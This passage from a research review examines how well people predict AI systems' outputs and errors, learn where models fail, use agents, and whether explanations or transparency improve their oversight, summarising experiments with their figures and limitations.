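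The studies also selected their items differently. Mayne and colleagues sampled ordinary cases, whereas Karvonen and colleagues searched for behaviour that seemed strange. Hase and Potts kept only related questions on which the predictor and the target model disagreed about the right answer. Explanations have the most room to help when behaviour is surprising, as with the classifier that recognised huskies by the snow. They helped little with such behaviour here, which suggests that self-explanations often omit the surprising part and can therefore fail on unexpected behaviour even if they are useful on average.

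Differences in the baselines suggest the same conclusion. Mayne and colleagues' predictors started with little more than a one-word answer, so an explanation gave them a lot of new information. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors could already read a full response, which often contained clues about how the model had reached it.

Finally, the benefit depends on the predictor. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the weakest predictor gained 11.9 points and the strongest only 4.8. The strongest had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because explanations removed about 34% of the weakest predictor's errors and 23% of the strongest's. More capable predictors seem to work out part of an explanation's content on their own. People are hard to place on this scale because they may know less than a language model about heart disease and more about why employees leave.

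Explanations that help language models make these predictions have therefore not yet been shown to help people. The only direct comparison involving people was small, used an older model, and found a clear increase in confidence but not in accuracy. A better test would give people the cases where explanations helped language models most, such as Mayne and colleagues' patient records, and include a control group that makes the same predictions twice without explanations.

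## How well do people know where an AI system will fail, and what improves that knowledge?

A person can predict a system's output without knowing that the output is wrong. For example, a traveller may know which English phrase a translation app will give for a French idiom, but not that the phrase means something else. A person can also expect a mistake, because they know the app does poorly on noisy recordings, without knowing which wrong words will appear. Predicting the output is equivalent to predicting whether it will be wrong only when there are two possible outputs and the person knows which is right.

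A system's error boundary separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) represents it as a function *f* that takes an input *x* and the system's output *h*(*x*), and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" if it isn't. People use their mental model of the boundary to make the same judgement from the information they can see, which may differ from what the system uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips her medication, while a system that predicts hospital readmissions has only her records.

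People often predict a system's output by asking what they would do themselves, which doesn't work where the system makes mistakes. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did best with algorithms that followed a single familiar concept and applied it as people would. One of these used GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality, so even a very complex system can be predictable. When an algorithm lacked even one of these properties, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. An algorithm that often makes mistakes doesn't apply the concept as people would, so it lacks one of them.

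Errors are also usually rare, so it is hard to beat the strategy of always predicting that the system will be correct. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, 149 people predicted whether an image classifier would label photos as being about baseball. The classifier was correct on 14 of every 20 photos, so this strategy would have scored 14 without catching any errors. The control group scored lower, averaging 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 in three rounds, despite getting feedback after every photo.

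### Which error boundaries people can learn

Bansal and colleagues built a game in which missing an error was expensive. An AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Participants could accept its judgement or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, the expected payoff from accepting is:

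4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents

Accepting therefore paid only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so participants could not judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. The score also depended on whether they acted on what they knew, so it partly measures appropriate reliance (accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones).

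In one version of the task, the AI system, Marvin, was wrong about small circles. One participant learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to reject those too, but went back to accepting a red one. She took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

People learned the boundary more easily when it involved fewer combinations of features, when the objects had fewer features to consider, and when the errors were consistent. They scored higher when one combination of features, such as red squares, caused errors than when two did, such as red squares and small circles. They also generally scored higher when the objects had fewer features. If Marvin was always right outside the problem group, the share of people making the best choice rose over time, even when Marvin got only 70% or 85% of the problem group wrong. When Marvin also got 15%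 of the other objects wrong, that share stayed near 50%.

The payoffs may explain part of this last result. With a 15% error rate, accepting Marvin's judgement earned an average of only 1 cent (20 × 0.85 − 16), so even someone who had found the pattern had little to gain from accepting. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to exclude spam, which probably made people seem to learn faster than they did.

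People's knowledge of where a system fails can go out of date. In earlier experiments, Bansal and colleagues found that updating a system to a more accurate version could make its users perform worse, because the new version failed on inputs they had learned to trust it with. They therefore recommend that developers avoid introducing new errors on such inputs.

### Judging a language model by a few answers

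Marvin's objects had a few visible features, but people can ask a language model almost anything, so they have to guess from the answers they have seen how well it will answer other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

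Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not lead people to revise their expectations, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that seemed likely to do so. The revisions followed consistent patterns. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry tended to change what people expected on a question about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom did not affect their expectations about arithmetic. A BERT model trained on the survey could predict which pairs would lead to a revision. It predicted one 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

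These habits matter because people choose which questions to give a model. If *h*(*x*|*f*) is the share of the time that people give model *f* the question *x*, and *t* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's performance in use is:

Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

A more capable model can be less accurate on the questions users choose to give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users see that the first model is limited and give it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. They see the second model solve hard problems and assume it can do all mathematics. If they give it ten questions of each kind, it gets 20 out of 30 right, or 67%, even though it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

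Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing people's expectations with the answers of eight language models. A score of 1 would mean people were certain of every answer the model got right and had no confidence in any it got wrong. They gave wrong answers more weight to represent more cautious users. In the table, a 99% threshold represents someone who uses the model only when at least 99% sure it will be right.

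| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, where Alpaca, one of the smallest, scored best. The score at 99% depends almost entirely on how confident people were about questions the model got wrong. This confidence averaged roughly 60% for both models.

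The reversal is weak evidence. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca was only 0.013, measured on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The expectations were also BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing one answer, so they might not match the beliefs of someone who has used a model for months. The evidence is clearer that GPT-4's large advantage disappeared when mistakes carried a heavy penalty. People did not become more doubtful about the particular questions it got wrong.

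No one appears to have replicated this with newer models. Those models make fewer errors on questions like these, and users have had more time to learn about them, so the size of the mismatch today is unknown.

### Teaching people a model's weaknesses

Telling people where a model fails could help if they generalise badly on their own. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried this by finding groups of questions that GPT-3.5 often got wrong and teaching users descriptions of them. The lessons did not improve the answers people gave with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that this was the wrong measure, because a person may correctly expect the model to fail but still use its answer for lack of a better one.

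Twenty people instead decided whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, learned the same descriptions, and then decided again for the same 20 questions. Eighteen people became better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was large. People without a graduate background in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others.

The improvement may not have come entirely from the lessons, because participants had already considered the same questions once and there was no untaught group for comparison. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the descriptions, which suggests a general change in how willing people were to use the model. On some topics accuracy fell, from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions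 that did not fit them.

Teaching also requires a model whose errors form patterns. Stringham and colleagues use two numbers to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching:

- Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern.
- The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a mathematics test, including 20 on fractions, and gets 30 fraction problems right. The category "fractions" has a coverage of 20% (20 of the 100 errors) and an error ratio of 0.67 (20 errors to 30 correct answers). A user who doesn't use the model for fractions will avoid a fifth of its errors but lose 30 correct answers.

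Stringham and colleagues grouped school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for groups with error ratios of at least 0.5. GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, covering 11.2%. People would have less to remember about GPT-4o, but it would help them anticipate a smaller share of its errors. Other groupings might reveal more patterns, but if a model's remaining errors are scattered, a short list of weaknesses can't describe them.

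### Learning where translations go wrong

People can also learn about errors from practice. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a task in which only some errors mattered. Forty-five people recruited online heard French passages one sentence at a time, read a machine translation of each sentence, and saw a multiple-choice question about the passage. They could request professional translations of any sentences before a separate AI system answered the question from the translated passage. Having an AI system answer kept participants' own general knowledge from affecting the result.

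A correct answer was worth 12 points, minus a share of the points for each sentence redone. A wrong answer cost 6 points. Suppose a passage has four sentences, and an error in the third would make the system answer wrongly:

| Sentences redone | Answer | Points | Points lost compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third only | Right | 12 − 3 = 9 | 0 |
| Second and third | Right | 12 − 6 = 6 | 3 |
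| All four | Right | 12 − 12 = 0 | 9 |
| None | Wrong | −6 | 15 |
| Second only | Wrong | −6 | 15 |

The last column shows simple regret, which falls as people get better at choosing. If all four translations were good enough, the best choice would be to redo none of them and earn 12 points.

These rewards favour caution. Suppose a participant suspects only one sentence, and *p* is the chance that it contains a serious error. Redoing the sentence guarantees 9 points, while leaving it earns 12(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 12 − 18*p* points on average. Redoing it is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/6.

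Each person worked through 16 passages, 11 of which contained an error that led to a wrong answer. Someone who never asked for a new translation would have scored −6 (5 × 12 − 11 × 6), and someone who had everything redone would have scored 0. A perfect score would have been 159 if every passage had four sentences and at most one serious error. Participants averaged 45, so they knew something about where the system failed but were far from knowing its error boundary.

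Han and colleagues divided participants by their knowledge of French, using self-reports and a test of how well they judged translations. Across all participants, points and correct answers rose during the task and simple regret fell. The 18 people with intermediate French improved fastest. The 14 fluent speakers also improved, but they had done well from the start. The 13 people with basic French did not learn to choose better, and their regret rose as they asked for more sentences to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer.

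Participants learned most readily from translations that were incomplete or unnatural, and from those affected by noise or similar-sounding words. They were slowest to use the topic. Most of the passages with serious errors were about sport, while most of those without were about science, so distrusting sports passages would have helped them predict errors. The boundary was simple in this respect, as in Marvin's easier games, but people still missed it. Han and colleagues suggest that participants did not consider topic because nothing on the screen labelled it.

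### Transcripts, warnings and displays

Han and colleagues also tested two kinds of help, with 15 people in each group. One group could read the system's transcript of the French audio, which might show that the system had misheard a word. Another saw probable errors highlighted in the English translation. The table gives average total points by level of French, and the share of questions answered correctly.

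| Help | Basic | Intermediate | Fluent | Everyone | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlights | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Highlights led to the most correct answers but the fewest points, because people tended to redo any sentence with a highlight, even when the error didn't affect the question. Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts do more to develop people's mental models. Transcripts seemed to help people with intermediate French most. Fluent speakers scored lower with transcripts, perhaps because they read instead of listening closely.

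Each combination of help and French level had only four to seven people, so one or two unusual participants could have produced these differences. The transcript group also included more people with intermediate French. Weighting the three French levels equally would shrink its lead over the group without help from 2.9 points to 1.4. Han and colleagues report statistically significant differences, but the study needs repeating with larger groups. Participants who got help had it throughout, so the study can't show whether they had learned where the system fails or were just following the cues they were given.

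The software that produced the highlights had access to a correct English version of the passage, which ordinary users would not have. Without one, the software would presumably miss more errors and raise more false alarms.

Extra information can also worsen people's own judgement. In the baseball study, one group saw the four photos that the classifier treated as most similar to the one being labelled. By the last round, this group correctly predicted 14.3 of the classifier's 20 labels, compared with 12.8 for the control group. But their accuracy at judging for themselves whether a photo was about baseball fell from 98.9% to about 93%, while the control group's stayed at about 98%. Someone checking a system's labels needs both abilities, because recognising an error requires knowing the right answer.

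Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested a display meant to warn people about a chatbot before they used it. Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, then rated how strongly they expected it to show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Next, 42 saw a circular chart of the chatbot's predicted traits, while the other 38 saw only trait definitions. Everyone could chat with the chatbot for ten minutes and revise their instructions.

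The chart was based on activity inside the language model, a small version of Llama. To measure empathy, for example, Karny and colleagues had the model answer questions when instructed to be caring and when instructed to be detached. They used the difference between its average internal activity in the two cases as a direction for empathy, then measured how far the activity produced by a participant's instructions pointed in that direction.

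Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the internal measure indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. Their predictions still correlated with the measure for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. People therefore had some idea of which instructions would produce a more empathetic chatbot, but overestimated how empathetic it would be.

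Karny and colleagues scored these predictions against the model's internal activity rather than what the chatbot said. A participant who expected an honest chatbot and got one would count as wrong if the internal score for honesty was low. The internal scores were also better measures of some traits than others. When the researchers generated instructions calling for different levels of a trait, those levels explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy and four other traits, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Converting participants' ratings to the same scale as the scores may also have made their predictions look more extreme than they were. This problem affects the correlations less than the claim that people misjudged 11 traits.

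After the chat, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more than those who hadn't (an average of 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13). This is modest evidence that the chart raised trust, because the change in trust from before the chart to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups. People liked the chart and wanted to use it again, but it did not change how they designed their chatbots. Both groups tried about 1.6 sets of instructions on average, and their final chatbots had similar traits. The chart also did not make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Participants did not predict the traits again after seeing it, so the study can't show whether their mental models improved.

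One participant's comment suggests how such a display might help. The participant had asked for honesty, saw from the chart that the chatbot did not prioritise it, and then caught the chatbot giving false information. A better test would check whether people who see the chart can predict which conversations will go wrong.

### What users expect of AI agents

Agents use websites and other software to carry out tasks with many steps, and they can fail at any step. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without an error only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A user who has seen it handle single steps well may not expect it to make errors in most 20-step tasks.

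In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used agents. Each attempted two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides for a talk, while thinking aloud. Participants usually succeeded because the researchers had chosen simple tasks they knew the agents could do.

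Participants often did not know what to expect from an agent. Some gave it only the first step of a task, intending to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote long, careful instructions because they thought everything depended on the first message. Some underestimated the agent. One participant thought it would need source material to make slides and was surprised when it did the research itself.

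Users also misunderstood an agent's requests for help. Operator sometimes asked people to take over its browser and sign in to Google Slides. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides, and one complained that it was "throwing the job back at me".

Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one technical failure, such as a website blocking the agent. Operator often froze without an error message, and many participants did not realise that anything had gone wrong. Some who noticed the lack of progress blamed their own computer's security settings or their inexperience. People who don't recognise a failure when it happens are unlikely to learn to predict the next one.

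During the tasks, the researchers asked participants what they expected to happen next, but did not score their answers. Researchers have scored people's predictions of game-playing agents, but no study, including any from 2026, appears to have done so for users of agents like Operator. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) predicted coding agents' next actions at 7,616 points, but used a statistical method instead of asking people. An agent's next action depended mainly on the latest output from its tools, and its search queries were harder to predict than the files it would open. Users who don't read tool output may therefore lack the information they most need to predict what an agent will do. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched a character take 20 steps in a simulated world and predicted its next five actions, but the character followed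 either a person's choices or a fixed script.

Researchers could adapt this format to commercial agents by pausing a recording before a sign-in page, a payment or a blocked website. Participants would predict whether the agent will continue, ask for help or get stuck, and say how sure they are.

### Model cards and other documentation

Developers publish documents that could tell people where a system fails. Model cards describe a model's intended uses, its performance for different groups and its known limitations. System cards cover a whole product and its risks, and some developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. No experiment appears to have tested whether reading any of these documents helps people predict a system's behaviour or errors.

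Model cards and published rules, in their usual form, may do little to help people predict where a system will fail. According to *Knowledge Cards* (2026), model cards may describe limitations in prose and for the system as a whole. For example, a spam filter's card might state that it misjudges 2% of messages, but a user can't work out from that figure which messages to check. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis by Liang and colleagues of a large number of model cards, which found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. Published rules describe what the developer wants the model to do, so a reader who assumes that the model always follows them will not expect the cases where it doesn't.

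More specific documents might work better. *MetaGAI* also cites a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues as showing that interactive model cards, which let readers explore a model's behaviour, support understanding better. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how a system performs on particular groups of cases. Stringham and colleagues taught their participants similar information, but their lessons included practice questions, which a document alone does not. Another experiment, *From Use to Oversight* (2026), gave people one of two descriptions of an AI writing assistant, but it mainly measured how they used the assistant and what they wrote.

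A simple, direct test would have one group read a system's card and another read a document of the same length without information about the system's failures. Both groups would then predict which of the system's answers to a new set of questions are wrong. A third group could spend the same time using the system with feedback, to show whether people learn more from reading about its errors than from encountering them.

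## Does a more accurate mental model lead to better oversight?

Oversight means noticing and questioning a system's behaviour, and correcting or stopping it. Advocates of transparency usually assume that a more accurate mental model makes people better at this.

Aviation and driving provide the best support for this assumption. *From Use to Oversight* cites decades of research on aircraft, medical devices and vehicles that has linked people's understanding of a system to how well they control it. One study analysed accidents and incidents in which flight crews were confused about which mode the auto-throttle was in. Another examined adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, and found that drivers who understood how it worked were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate the controls.

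These findings may not apply to AI systems that give advice or write text. Cockpit hazards are often well defined, such as an aircraft leaving its flight path, whereas an AI system's error may be one wrong answer among many plausible ones. Even someone who can predict a spam filter perfectly still has to correct its mistakes, for example by opening the junk folder, recognising a genuine invoice that the filter put there and moving it out.

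### Easier to predict, harder to correct

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues measured how well the same people could predict a model's output and correct its mistakes. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments, in which participants estimated apartments' selling prices with a model's help. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model was linear, with a fixed weight for each fact it used.

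The first experiment had 1,250 participants, 252 of whom had no model. The others had either a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms or one that used all eight facts about each apartment. Half of each group could see their model's weights. The two models gave the same price for all but one of the test apartments, so almost the only difference between these four groups was how the researchers presented the model.

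After practising on ten apartments, participants with a model worked through 12 new ones. For each apartment, they guessed the model's price, saw the actual model price, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. The researchers calculated:

simulation error = |model's price − participant's guess at the model's price|

deviation = |model's price − participant's own estimate|

A low simulation error means the participant can predict the model. A low deviation means the participant follows its advice, which is sensible when the model is right. But when the model badly overprices an apartment, a participant who catches the mistake will have a high deviation.

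People who could see the weights of the two-fact model predicted it best, and those who could see all the weights of the eight-fact model predicted worst, behind even people who saw no weights. The two groups' average simulation errors differed by $129,000, on apartments that sold for an average of $1.2 million. However, people with the visible two-fact model did not follow its advice significantly more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model. Following it more closely would have helped them on the ten ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

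The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The researchers had invented it to exploit a weakness in the model, which added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the apartment's size. The model priced it at $1.5 million. People who could see the weights had the information they needed to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model gave an average estimate of $1.48 million.

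The researchers had expected visible weights to help people catch such mistakes. They ran three more experiments to check the result and explain it:

| Experiment | People recruited | Main change | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the unusual apartment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | No |
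| 4, without a warning | 397 | No guess at the model's price | Yes |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | Message about the unusual layout | No |

The third experiment also used another measure of how closely people follow advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

For example, if someone first estimates $1 million, sees the model's price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million, the weight of advice is 0.25. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the visible two-fact model and the hidden eight-fact model.

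Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest information overload as one reason for the results. The weights gave participants more to look at, so they may have been less likely to notice that the apartment was odd. In the third experiment, participants had already studied every apartment before the model appeared. In the fourth, the warning directed their attention to the number of bedrooms and bathrooms.

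The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants' guesses at the model's price stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. People who couldn't see the weights apparently assumed that the model would take the strange layout into account, so they guessed too low, and those low guesses may have pulled their own estimates towards a more sensible price. People who predicted the model accurately saw its mistaken price twice, in their own guess and in the model's output.

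Anchoring on these guesses can't be the whole explanation, because showing the weights still did harm in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the model's price. Information overload is consistent with the results of all four experiments, but the researchers did not measure what people looked at. Seeing a simple formula might also make people think its result is justified, and a warning could counteract that too. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-fact model were slightly more confident in its prices than people with the hidden eight-fact model, but the second experiment did not reproduce this difference.

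The evidence about large mistakes comes from lay people using a very simple model on a few unusual apartments, most of them invented. Still, the harmful effect appeared in three samples. The experiments show that a transparency intervention can improve people's predictions of a system while making them worse at correcting its mistakes.

### The same explanations in two tasks

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked whether a prediction test can identify which explanation will help people make decisions. Participants saw 24 photos of meals, and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate.

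The AI gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four photos of meals it had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had detected. Either could reveal a mistake. When the AI misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the example photos showed fries. In another case, the ingredient list included avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

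In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no help. Everyone who saw explanations got example photos for half the meals and ingredient lists for the other half.

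| | Example photos | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

The prediction test showed no difference in accuracy between the explanations, but people making decisions caught significantly more of the AI's errors with example photos than with ingredient lists. They still preferred the AI with ingredient lists and trusted it more, so their preferences were also misleading. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

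They think the results differed because the tasks demanded different amounts of effort. People who have to predict an AI's answer from an explanation must think about the explanation, while people making a decision can just accept the AI's recommendation. Participants in the prediction experiment found ingredient lists more mentally demanding, so people making decisions may not have bothered to check them. They may also have taken a list of ingredients as a sign that the AI was competent.

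This account is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways. People predicting the AI knew the true fat content. People making decisions did not, and they seem to have known little about the subject, since those without any help were right only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Each participant also saw only about three AI errors with each kind of explanation. And because different people did the two tasks, the study can't show whether those who predict an AI well are also good at catching its mistakes.

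The researchers then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while making the same decisions in person. Eight preferred the example photos, and ten found them easier to understand. These preferences resembled those of the people who had predicted the AI, even though this group was making decisions instead. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants think harder about them. If so, a think-aloud study may overstate how much attention people pay to explanations in ordinary use. The evidence is only suggestive, because the group was small and recruited differently.

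The comments also showed how an explanation can make people defer to a system. One participant reasoned that if the AI could recognise steak, it "knows more about steak fat than I do". Others said example photos made errors easier to spot, but they agreed with more of the AI's wrong recommendations when they saw photos. Some did not notice that the meal differed from the examples, and others thought it was similar enough.

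Explanations of either kind seemed to improve decisions overall. People were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% with recommendations alone. But only 19 people saw recommendations alone, and the statistical test treated each person's 24 answers as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. A larger experiment, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, found no clear benefit. Its 300 participants judged either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a person had a high income. The AI's predictions improved judgements about income. Adding rules from Anchor to explain the predictions did not significantly improve accuracy or help people distinguish the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

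### Teaching people how a writing assistant works

These explanations concerned particular outputs or a simple formula. *From Use to Oversight* instead tested whether general knowledge of how a language model works helps people catch its errors. The researchers recruited 48 people in Montreal who knew little about AI writing assistants and asked them to write a cover letter with one. When a participant pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. Participants could also type instructions to steer its suggestions.

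Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including how a language model produced suggestions and how the system filtered them. The researchers meant the short video to produce a functional mental model and the long one a structural mental model.

The researchers altered the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake. They expected people who had seen the longer video to accept fewer of these suggestions and write more accurate letters.

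The longer video improved understanding. People who had watched it averaged 6.1 correct answers on a seven-question test, compared with 5.2 for the others. For example, 79% knew that the assistant filtered suggestions before displaying them, compared with 21% of the other group. But the finished letters of those who watched the longer video contained more language errors per word, as counted by the proofreading tool Grammarly. The difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.67).

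They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. At their average rate, a 300-word letter would include about 3.3 faulty suggestions, compared with 1.8 for the other group. Faulty suggestions made up 22.6% of all the suggestions they accepted, compared with 14.6% for the other group, but this difference was not significant. Accepting suggestions at random would have produced about 40%, so both groups were exercising some oversight.

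The researchers suggest that the explanation may have caused overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its performance warrants. People who watched the longer video found the assistant somewhat easier to use, and learning how it worked may have made it seem more competent. However, the survey did not ask directly about trust. Both groups disagreed that the suggestions were free of errors, and everyone interviewed had noticed mistakes. The longer-video group may instead have focused more on what the suggestions said and less on their spelling. They had also watched five more minutes of video before starting, which could have affected their attention.

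There are several reasons to be cautious about the harmful effect itself:

- The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction, but the result went against their hypothesis. A two-sided test gives a *p*-value of about 0.025, so the difference would still count as significant.
- The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons.
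- Only 42% of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. When the researchers took this into account, the difference in faulty suggestions per word was no longer significant (*p* = 0.073). They did not report the same adjustment for errors in the finished letters.
- In an earlier pilot with eight people, those who learned how the assistant worked accepted a smaller share of faulty suggestions (11%, against 22%).

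The effect was also narrow. The two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and wrote a similar share of their letters themselves. Raters found no significant difference in the letters' relevance, flow or tone. Leaving some mistakes in may have been reasonable for a participant who cared more about finishing a persuasive letter than about removing every mistake.

The study's most important limit is that the video didn't teach participants what caused the mistakes they had to catch. The researchers had inserted the mistakes through a separate step, so understanding how a language model continues a sentence gave participants no reason to expect them. Knowing that the assistant filters its suggestions might even lead someone to expect clean text. The study therefore shows that knowing how a system works may not help people catch unrelated errors. It doesn't test whether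 people would benefit from learning what causes the errors, as the drivers in the cruise control study may have.

Understanding an AI better could plausibly lead people to overtrust it, but these studies don't establish that overtrust caused the missed errors. The evidence that explanations raise trust or confidence is stronger. In the meal experiment, people who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations, and Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident without becoming much more accurate.

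### Knowing one's own limits

Explanations can also change how people see their own abilities. *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested whether this helps them decide which cases to leave to an AI. Participants chose whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to the AI, without seeing what the AI would predict.

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents each estimated the listing prices of four apartments. Some first saw charts of how each of eight features, such as living space, affected the AI's prices in general, along with three worked examples. The others saw the same examples without explanations. Before starting, the agents stated how likely they were to estimate a price to within 10% of the real one.

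The agents were overconfident. Without explanations, they expected to be right 54% of the time but were right only 11% of the time. With explanations, they expected to be right 44% of the time and were right 14% of the time. Their accuracy did not improve significantly, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 43 to 29 percentage points.

Agents who had seen explanations also delegated more often and more effectively. The table covers the three apartments whose details each agent could see before choosing:

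| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| Average error on apartments delegated | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Average error overall | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The AI was much more accurate than the agents, so delegating more apartments would have reduced the overall error even if agents had chosen the apartments at random. But the change in the share delegated would by itself have reduced the error only to about €290,000. Most of the improvement came from smaller errors on both the apartments agents kept and those they delegated.

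One possible reason is that the explanations taught agents to estimate prices better. To check this, the researchers had each agent make one of the four delegation decisions before seeing any details of the apartment. If agents had become better at pricing, they should also have made smaller errors on the apartments they kept rather than delegated in this condition. They did not, which suggests that they had instead become better at recognising which cases they would get wrong. The check used one apartment per agent, so it could have missed a modest improvement in pricing.

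The explanations improved agents' delegation without measurably improving their mental models of the AI. Agents who had seen explanations were not noticeably better at guessing the AI's price for each apartment, and their beliefs about how accurate the AI was and how it weighed the features did not change significantly.

The second experiment found similar but smaller effects. The researchers recruited 200 finance and insurance workers and analysed data from the 152 who passed attention checks. Participants decided whether to delegate predictions about 30 loans, half of which had ended in default. Explanations reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 11.8 to 4.2 points, raised the share of loans delegated from 53.5% to 59.1%, and raised overall accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%.

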